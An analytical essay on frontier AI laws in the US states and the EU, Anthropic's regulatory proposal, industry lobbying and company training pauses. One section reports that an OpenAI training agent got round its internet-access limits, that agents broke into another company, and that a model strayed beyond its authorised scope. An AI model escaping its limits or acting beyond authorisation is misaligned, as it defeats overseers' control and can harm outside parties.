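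Illinois went furthest, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records a House vote of 110 to 0 in favor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on its safety framework and reports, and the company must publish the findings with any necessary redactions. The fines match New York's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a company operating without the required disclosure statement can also owe $1,000 a day.

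### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller developers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video from a prompt and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American threshold.

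Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

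None of these duties depends on revenue. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for Anthropic would be nearly $2 billion at its August revenue rate. For a company with €50 million in turnover, it would be €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover. Fines must be proportionate, so a small company would probably pay far less than the maximum, but the formula does not guarantee this.

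CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with the European rules, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation, even when they seemed minor. In AI rules, a definition determines whether a start-up has any obligations.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's June proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), combines Europe's 10^25 threshold with a minimum of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Unlike the state laws, it has no lower tier. If a developer with $300 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget trained a 10^27 model, it would have no duties under the proposal, but SB 53 would require it to publish a short report and disclose incidents.

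Under Anthropic's proposal, covered developers would have to certify every year that they had followed their safety frameworks, and name the executive responsible. They would also have to protect their models against theft, including by insiders, and test those defences regularly. Within six months of the law's passage, they would need to start using an independent evaluator, who could publish concerns about the company. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, so the largest companies would face the largest fines, though Anthropic doesn't propose an amount.

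Anthropic suggests several options for how the government could stop a dangerous model. An agency might fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One suggested safeguard would require the agency to go to court first. Another would let it act only on listed violations, such as an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own judgement of the danger.

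| Rule | Whom it covers | Who has the heaviest duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with yearly audits | $1 million, then $3 million |
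| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, roughly those above 10^23 operations | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | The same developers | Rises with global revenue |

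### The bills in Congress

Democrats are due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their supporters will have to introduce them again.

The most developed bipartisan text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its main subjects as transparency, audits and federal preemption (overriding state law). Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

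Federal preemption of state AI laws would most affect companies just above the revenue threshold. A company with $600 million in revenue would have to file statements in New York and Illinois, hire an auditor in Illinois and meet different reporting deadlines in California. Complying would cost Google about as much, but Google has far more revenue. A single federal law could therefore help smaller competitors. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal, and even then it supports overriding them only on matters the federal law covers. All three state laws would let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead, which would remove some of the duplication.

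Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by a fixed amount of compute, so it could cover a small company that cheaply trained a dangerous model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have to give the government access to covered models. The government could not refuse permission to release them or order changes. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency would offer guidance on security threats. Other bills would impose far heavier burdens. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would prohibit superintelligence, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require emergency shutdowns.

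### Do the proposals favour small companies?

Amodei's claim that Anthropic's proposals hold back frontier companies and help smaller ones is only partly right. The published texts spare small companies, but they are much weaker evidence that challengers in general gain an advantage.

Suppose an annual audit costs every company $20 million. The table gives the cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption below $500 million.

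| Annual revenue | Share without exemption | Share with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $65 billion, Anthropic's August rate | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $200 billion, roughly Meta's revenue in 2025 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption spares the smallest company an audit that would put it out of business. It also gives that company an advantage over its large competitors, which have to pay, but $20 million is so little for Anthropic that the advantage is negligible. The company with $600 million in revenue still pays about 100 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does.

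The exemption could also discourage companies from growing past its revenue limit. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue owes $20 million. If it keeps 10 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $200 million more in sales to recover the fee. A start-up that doubles its revenue every year will barely notice, but a slower-growing one might. Similarly, after Congress tightened American accounting rules in 2002, companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million got repeated delays before they had to comply with the costliest part. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found evidence that some companies stayed small to keep the exemption, for example by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. Lawmakers could reduce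 the incentive to stay small by phasing in audits as revenue grows.

WIRED questioned whether the exemption in Anthropic's proposal would cover every start-up. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state governments, told the magazine it was "hard to imagine" a start-up meeting the threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. WIRED is right about the spending test. A start-up that spends $1.1 billion a year on research would come under Anthropic's proposal before it sold anything, although the revenue tests in the state laws would spare it from the heavier duties. But a company with that budget is hardly small, and if its model is dangerous, the public has as much reason to want it tested as to want Anthropic's tested.

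Compute thresholds will also reach more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. If prices fall by 30 per cent a year, the larger run will cost less than $25 million in five years. The American revenue tests would still exempt small companies from the heavier duties. The European rules have no such test, so a start-up with $14 million to spend on chips could already face the duties meant for models with systemic risk.

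Lawmakers can also lower the thresholds. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can make them. Anthropic doesn't say whether its exemption for companies with little revenue would remain if a capability test later replaced the compute threshold. If it didn't, Amodei's claim could become false a few years after the law passed.

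Meta gets nothing from the exemptions, but it is the largest company in the table, so the fee would burden it least. Other duties could matter more than the fee. Anthropic's proposal would require a developer to publish a detailed report, called a system card, when it generally released a model materially more capable in one of the risk areas than its own previous models. A challenger that was catching up would therefore have to publish one even if the leader had been selling an equally capable model for months. This is fair, because equally capable models would be held to the same standard, but it doesn't give challengers the advantage that Amodei described.

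One provision does favour established companies. Anthropic wants official channels through which covered developers could warn the government and one another about distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a better model's answers without permission. The warnings would have a safety purpose, because distillation can transfer dangerous abilities to a developer with weak safeguards. They would also help leading companies stop cheaper imitators from copying their work, and small developers not covered by the law might not receive them. Critics who suspect that commercial interests shaped the details have a stronger case here than with the audit rules.

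The texts are therefore evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants rules only it can afford to follow, but they provide little evidence about whether it wants to hold back rivals as large as OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### What compliance costs

The $20 million in the example is an assumption. Reliable measurements are scarce because SB 53 has applied only since January 2026 and the other two state laws have not taken effect. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so their extra cost is mostly legal review, filing and any testing they would otherwise have skipped.

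The most detailed estimates come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. The researchers estimated compliance costs at about €29,000 a year per system, or 17 per cent of an assumed development cost of €170,000. A company that had to set up a quality management system from scratch would pay another €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

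Benjamin Mueller (2021) used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the act. He calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40 per cent of its profit. Renda and two colleagues replied that he had misread the study. They said many companies would not pay the full amount because they already had quality management systems and good practices. Both sides relied on forecasts made before the act's text was final.

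Even Mueller's figure is about a fiftieth of the assumed $20 million audit. That amount is still plausible for a frontier developer, because its models are far more complex than a hiring tool and very large listed companies pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year. But auditors charge small companies much less than large ones, so 40 per cent of revenue is a deliberately harsh assumption for a company that earns $50 million.

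Delay could easily cost more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would add $6 billion a year to a leading company's sales. A one-month delay by the authorities would lose the company about $500 million, or 25 times the cost of the audit. The loss grows with sales, so the leaders lose the most in dollars. A start-up with one product and six months of cash might still suffer more, because it could run out of money before the model reached customers. A testing law's effect on competition will therefore depend heavily on how quickly the testers work. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If there are too few evaluators, a newcomer in Illinois could struggle to find one within its 90 days, while established companies kept theirs under contract.

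### The data-protection precedent

Economists have measured what happened to competition after Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data, took effect in May 2018. The regulation applies to companies of all sizes, with only minor relief for small ones.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic, before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share, and most of the increase in concentration came from vendors that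 use personal data.

The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares. If one vendor has 40 per cent of a market and six others have 10 per cent each, the result is

0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22.

If two of the small vendors disappear and the rest keep their sales, the largest vendor's share rises to 50 per cent and each of the other four has 12.5 per cent. The sum of the squared shares is then 0.31. The market is more concentrated even though the largest vendor has won no new customers.

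This supports the critics' theory, but the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. The effect lasted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely. The initial shock may partly have reflected fear of enforcement that did not come as quickly as websites expected. Critics who quote only the 17 per cent and defenders of regulation who quote only the recovery both give an incomplete account.

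Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) found larger effects on phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the regulation caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the regulation reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

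The fall in new apps is the more troubling result. Developers can't tell in advance which app will succeed, so a rule that discourages thousands of mediocre ones may also discourage a few that millions of people would have loved. But the estimate depends heavily on timing, so other changes in the store around May 2018 could account for part of the fall. The long-run figures also depend on the model's assumptions and leave out the value of the privacy people gained.

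Both studies are better evidence about rules that cover small companies than about the American frontier laws, which mostly don't. An app developer in 2018 had to comply whatever its revenue. A California start-up has no duties under SB 53 if it trains a smaller model, and few if it trains a frontier model, until it earns $500 million. The American laws also mostly lack the mechanism that led websites to favour large vendors, because businesses that buy AI have no duties under them and so no legal reason to prefer a well-known supplier. The European AI Act is more like the rule in the studies. Its obligations start at much lower thresholds, and a company that builds on someone else's model relies on that supplier for documentation, so it may feel safer buying from a large one.

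There are far fewer frontier developers than app makers. An app store that loses a third of its apps still has more than anyone could try, but if there were a dozen frontier developers and a rule drove out four, customers would lose a great deal.

### Open-weight models

The state laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. A developer that does this must publish the same reports as a company that sells access, which it can do easily. Duties that continue after publication are harder to meet, because the developer can neither see nor change the copies that strangers hold.

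Keeping the weights secret is the most obvious of these. All three state laws avoid the problem by requiring large developers to describe their protections only for "unreleased" weights. The European AI Act requires security for models with systemic risk without making that distinction, but the code of practice the Commission endorsed in 2025 ends the commitment once a developer makes the weights public.

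An open-weight developer also can't monitor how people use its model. The state laws generally count the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers an incident, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has happened. They don't require developers to watch every copy. The European duty to keep track of serious incidents is harder to meet, though a developer can still collect reports from users and the press.

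An open-weight developer cannot recall its model, because thousands of anonymous users may hold copies that no fine could make them delete. The state laws don't require a recall, but in Europe the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. An open-weight developer could comply only in part, by deleting its own copy and asking hosting sites to do the same. Anthropic's proposal has the same difficulty, because it would let the authorities restrict access to models already in use.

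The last problem is keeping safeguards in place, because an open-weight developer, unlike a company that runs its own model, cannot improve its filters when someone gets round them. The state laws require large developers to describe how they reduce catastrophic risks and to follow their own frameworks, but they don't set a level of safety that every model must reach. An open-weight developer can therefore comply by describing its safeguards honestly and following its framework. New York's legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped that prohibition.

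Anthropic's proposal would bring a similar test back. The authorities could act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Two equally capable models could get different results, because a closed model keeps its filters while an open one may lose them within days. This would seriously disadvantage covered open-weight developers such as Meta. Kahn reports that Amodei told critics in August he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their specific risks, and the proposal exempts small open-weight developers entirely. The disadvantage follows from a real difference in risk, so people who fear AI would want the test as much as Meta's rivals would.

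European law gives small open-weight developers partial relief. Those that use a genuinely free licence and publish enough information about the model do not have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the relief ends if the model poses systemic risk.

Companies that adapt open models are mostly exempt from the American laws. California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a tiny fraction of that is not covered. The Illinois General Assembly's definition omits this condition and covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model with enough computing power. A court would probably interpret it the same way as the other two, but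 the legislature could easily clarify the wording.

The definition of catastrophic risk in all three state laws also creates a difficulty for open models, because it excludes only information that people could already get from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer whose model explains something dangerous can therefore point to a textbook that explains it too, but not to another AI model that anyone can download. Europe's code of practice exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is already public. The European approach makes more sense for a developer behind the frontier, because guarding its weights prevents little harm once criminals can download something better.

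## What companies have done

Sam Altman asked the US Senate on 16 May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful AI models. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He took this back within two days. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the threat as an example of companies resisting oversight.

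A company's position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants than a speech calling for regulation, because the speech commits it to very little, while the bill may pass and bind it.

### Positions on actual laws

In June 2023 TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to soften the EU's draft AI Act. The company did not want the act to class general-purpose models as "high-risk", a label that carried heavy duties. It had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers might use it in risky ways. The text that the European Parliament adopted that June did not treat such models as high-risk by default. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the result.

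OpenAI's two requests were compatible in principle. The licences Altman described to the Senate were for future models above some level of capability, while the European duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling. Someone who feared only future models could sincerely take both positions, but so could someone who supported rules only while they were hypothetical.

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to keep the ability to shut those models down. The attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks from such models. Musk supported it, although xAI would have had to comply, and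 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and most of the power to enforce the rules before harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

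Both sides can cite this episode. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to give up enforcement before harm occurred, and in 2026, when it was much richer and the risks were clearer, it asked Congress to create a power to block models before release. On the other hand, under Sacks's theory Anthropic should have pushed for the strictest version of a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta were all fighting, but it asked for a weaker one. Perhaps it did so because it was much smaller than Google and Meta and would have felt the burden more, but in that case it was behaving like an ordinary company that dislikes regulation, not like one using regulation to slow its rivals.

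The larger companies responded in 2025 when the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan. OpenAI proposed that companies which voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. In effect, companies would be excused from binding laws in return for cooperation they could end. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Both appealed to competition between countries. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's remark that "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

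Anthropic's submission made no such request. When Congress considered a ten-year block on state AI laws a few months later, Amodei argued against it in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so it had little new to disclose. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of industry influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, quotes a former congressional staffer on why a large company might like such a law. The company can get its existing practices written into the rules, spend nothing more itself, and force its competitors "to be operating at that level". This motive fits SB 53 better than the usual claim that large companies want to crush start-ups, because the law doesn't cover most start-ups.

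OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. It asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had met equivalent federal or European commitments. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported the bill, said OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. Even if that was the reason, demanding an opponent's correspondence with legislators seems inconsistent with welcoming regulation.

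In 2026 both companies backed new California bills. OpenAI's position changed more, since it had not previously endorsed some of them. But it endorsed them weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when opposing safety bills would have looked very bad.

Anthropic's record is more consistent than OpenAI's, but neither company has supported strict rules from the beginning. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI mostly tried to lighten or avoid particular laws while its chief executive warned about the technology. This is hard to explain as an attempt to burden rivals, because OpenAI passed up several chances to do so. A simpler commercial motive, the wish to be left alone by regulators, explains it well.

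### How companies influence policy

Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, covering AI and many other subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Lobbying disclosures list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so researchers who want to know what companies ask for in private have to find people who attended the meetings.

Wei and colleagues did this in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States, and contacted nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered for AI. The most common answers were:

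- Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Companies influence which problems officials discuss, for example by describing AI as an arms race with China that regulation would lose.
- Advocacy came up in 13. It includes private meetings, dinners, and lobbying through trade associations, which can make one large member's view look like the consensus of an industry.
- Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers and think tanks that advise officials.
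- Nine covered information management, which usually means withholding facts about models that only the developer knows.
- Seven covered the prestige that makes officials defer to industry figures, and seven covered influence through the media.

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it mattered. One thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That second reason no longer applies, since Anthropic now has a market worth protecting.

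The numbers show how many interviews mentioned a practice, not how often companies do it, and 17 interviews is a small sample. Most of those interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried about what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken regulation. In the public argument, however, "regulatory capture" nearly always means a leading company demanding too much regulation.

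Small companies can seek weaker rules too. Two interviewees independently brought up Mistral, a French AI start-up. Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, helped found it and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted it. If he had fully succeeded, a start-up would have gained at the public's expense through no fault of the leading laboratories.

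The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes how researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities looked for corporate influence in news articles about major AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared them with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. They recorded 249 instances, most often attempts to shape the terms of debate or get round existing law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. Reporters write about conflict and miss quiet meetings, so the count is better evidence of which methods exist than of how common each one is.

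Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in their 2025 paper *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' use of safety techniques such as model evaluations and alignment can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. When a company designs a test, runs it and publishes the result, officials have a convenient reason not to design their own. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling more dangerous models. Yew and Judge's argument is about the effects of these techniques, so it can't show that a company developed them for this purpose, and a test that makes a developer look good can also catch a dangerous model.

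Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the related suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposals from 10 federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, form letters and unreadable files. They used a language model to find every source the comments cited, checked the model's accuracy against about 100 documents they had marked up by hand, and sorted the sources and commenters into types.

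In comments of the same length, universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of business comments cited the company's own material, but many other commenters also cited their own, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citation.

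Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. They also think the result is at odds with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Both conclusions seem fair, but the study examines only written comments and doesn't measure influence. A company that can meet with officials has less need to cite sources in its comments. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may be submitted through them. The business category also includes every kind of company that commented, and frontier developers are a tiny part of it.

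### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also paid to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that prefers a light national framework to state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were its leading backers. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees for state races.

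On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards. At that point, the money against strict regulation was about nine times Anthropic's gift, though these figures are early commitments, not totals for the whole campaign.

That ratio counts against the idea that the AI industry as a whole wants to be regulated. Some of the industry does, but more of its political money went to opposing regulation. This fits Carpenter and Moss's view that companies today try to reduce regulation more often than they try to extend it.

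Brockman's donations complicate OpenAI's position. He gave the money personally, and a company does not control its president's politics. But someone judging in September whether OpenAI really wanted the California bills it had just endorsed could reasonably consider that its president was financing a campaign against a legislator who had written a similar law.

Anthropic's $20 million gift is weak evidence of sincerity. At its August revenue rate, the company takes in that much in less than three hours. The gift supported candidates who would regulate Anthropic, but a company that wanted its rivals regulated would support the same people.

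### What the accusers stand to gain

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some talk about capture, particularly when companies make accusations "that seem to serve their own interests". Their examples include Andreessen, Yann LeCun (then chief AI scientist at Meta) and Clément Delangue (head of Hugging Face). All three had a stake in open models or in start-ups that build on them. In November 2025, shortly before leaving Meta to start his own company, LeCun accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulators would get rid of open-source models.

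The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, held stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. Ethics waivers allowed him to work on AI policy anyway, and he disputed the article. Someone with a broad portfolio of AI start-ups gains if development stays fast and rules stay light, whether or not Sacks is right about Anthropic.

Chip sellers have a different interest. If developers trained fewer large models, they would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would lose sales even if all its customers survived. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) mentions that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei that year for wanting chip controls. But in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it also gains when Anthropic does well.

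A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads Anthropic's whole record, including its limits on military use, as a plan to build "an AI safety narrative that reinforces its market position". The centre thinks Anthropic adopted those limits to look responsible. Its staff work in China, the country that Anthropic most wants to deprive of chips, so they have little reason to be charitable. Anyone who accepts their reading also has to explain why Anthropic kept the limits after losing the Pentagon's business over them.

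Karpf writes about technology companies for a living, and Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, writes books about algorithms. Neither is trying to sell a rival model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Giansiracusa in June 2026, after Anthropic had suggested a worldwide arrangement for slowing or pausing AI. Anthropic had offered to slow only if the other leading laboratories did too, and nobody expected them to. Giansiracusa did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down", because he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed, a prediction that could be checked against Anthropic's later conduct.

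### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed.) It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Late in September, an agent in another training run got round the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause any training, testing or use of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model.

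These pauses must have cost OpenAI money, because it was earning billions of dollars a month in a market where customers change supplier when a better model appears. A company that thought the danger was invented would have gained nothing in return for that loss.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause. Its agents had already broken into another company, and in tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Businesses would not want to give such a model access to their email and databases, and might sue if it did damage there. A purely commercial company with competent lawyers would probably have shelved the model too. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the faults seriously, but much weaker evidence of its motives.

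OpenAI also started selling again quickly. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It used the time to better protect its weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no particular safety problem had caused it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed recent accidents.

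According to Mynavi News, Anthropic moved several dozen technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models to safety and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others. It will delay again in January if the improvements fall short, though small-scale research continues. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone.

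How much did six weeks cost? Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, by the figure that thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose the next model would have raised sales by 10 per cent, and that a six-week delay in training delays those sales by six weeks. Anthropic then loses

0.10 × $1.3 billion × 6 ≈ $0.8 billion.

The delay's estimated cost of $0.8 billion is 0.06 per cent of the company's value, which Scripps News puts at around $1.3 trillion. If the delay made investors even slightly more confident in the company, its shareholders gained overall. The estimate leaves out the loss of lead time, which might matter much more if each model helps to build the next. It also treats all lost sales as lost profit.

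*Same Song, New Ticker*, from a software engineer's newsletter called Tech Trenches, raises a more basic problem. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and the company decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter's author still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares, and a false statement there carries legal risk. He objects that Anthropic presented the delay to investors in October as a risk and to the public in November as leadership.

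The METR staff who now work inside Anthropic could in principle confirm the dates. But thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality" at Anthropic or OpenAI, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. The delay would be much better evidence if an evaluator could see the training schedule and say publicly whether the company kept to it.

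Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. By the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models, which Tech Trenches describes as a hold on some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. Selling existing models while slowing work on the next ones is consistent with Amodei's fear, which is mostly about future models. But sales also fund that work, and each release pressures competitors to respond.

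The S-1 also makes Anthropic's intentions look less cautious than its essays do. On thezvi's reading, the company told investors that it would accept evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Its business plan depends on AI that builds better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build it. The 14-day rule is a small unilateral exception, and some evidence against Giansiracusa, because a company going at full speed would not have adopted it or postponed a training run.

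### Earlier delays

Anthropic's longest recent delay, holding Mythos back from February to June 2026, is harder to dismiss. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic sacrificed part of the lead that Sacks thinks it is trying to protect. But the delay also helped the company's reputation, as critics noticed at the time, and a model that finds security holes could have exposed it to enormous claims if criminals had used it.

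Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and kept it private partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI then became a household name. Few customers had heard of Anthropic or knew Claude existed, so the company could expect little publicity from holding it back. That makes the episode better evidence of its motives than anything it has done since its warnings became famous. However, the company could not have known how much it was giving up, and the only account of its reasons is its own.

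### Commercial reasons to be careful

Companies had several reasons for caution in 2026 that did not depend on fearing AI. Sacks had pointed to product liability, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that its insurance might not be adequate. A company that cannot insure against a disaster has a strong financial reason to prevent one.

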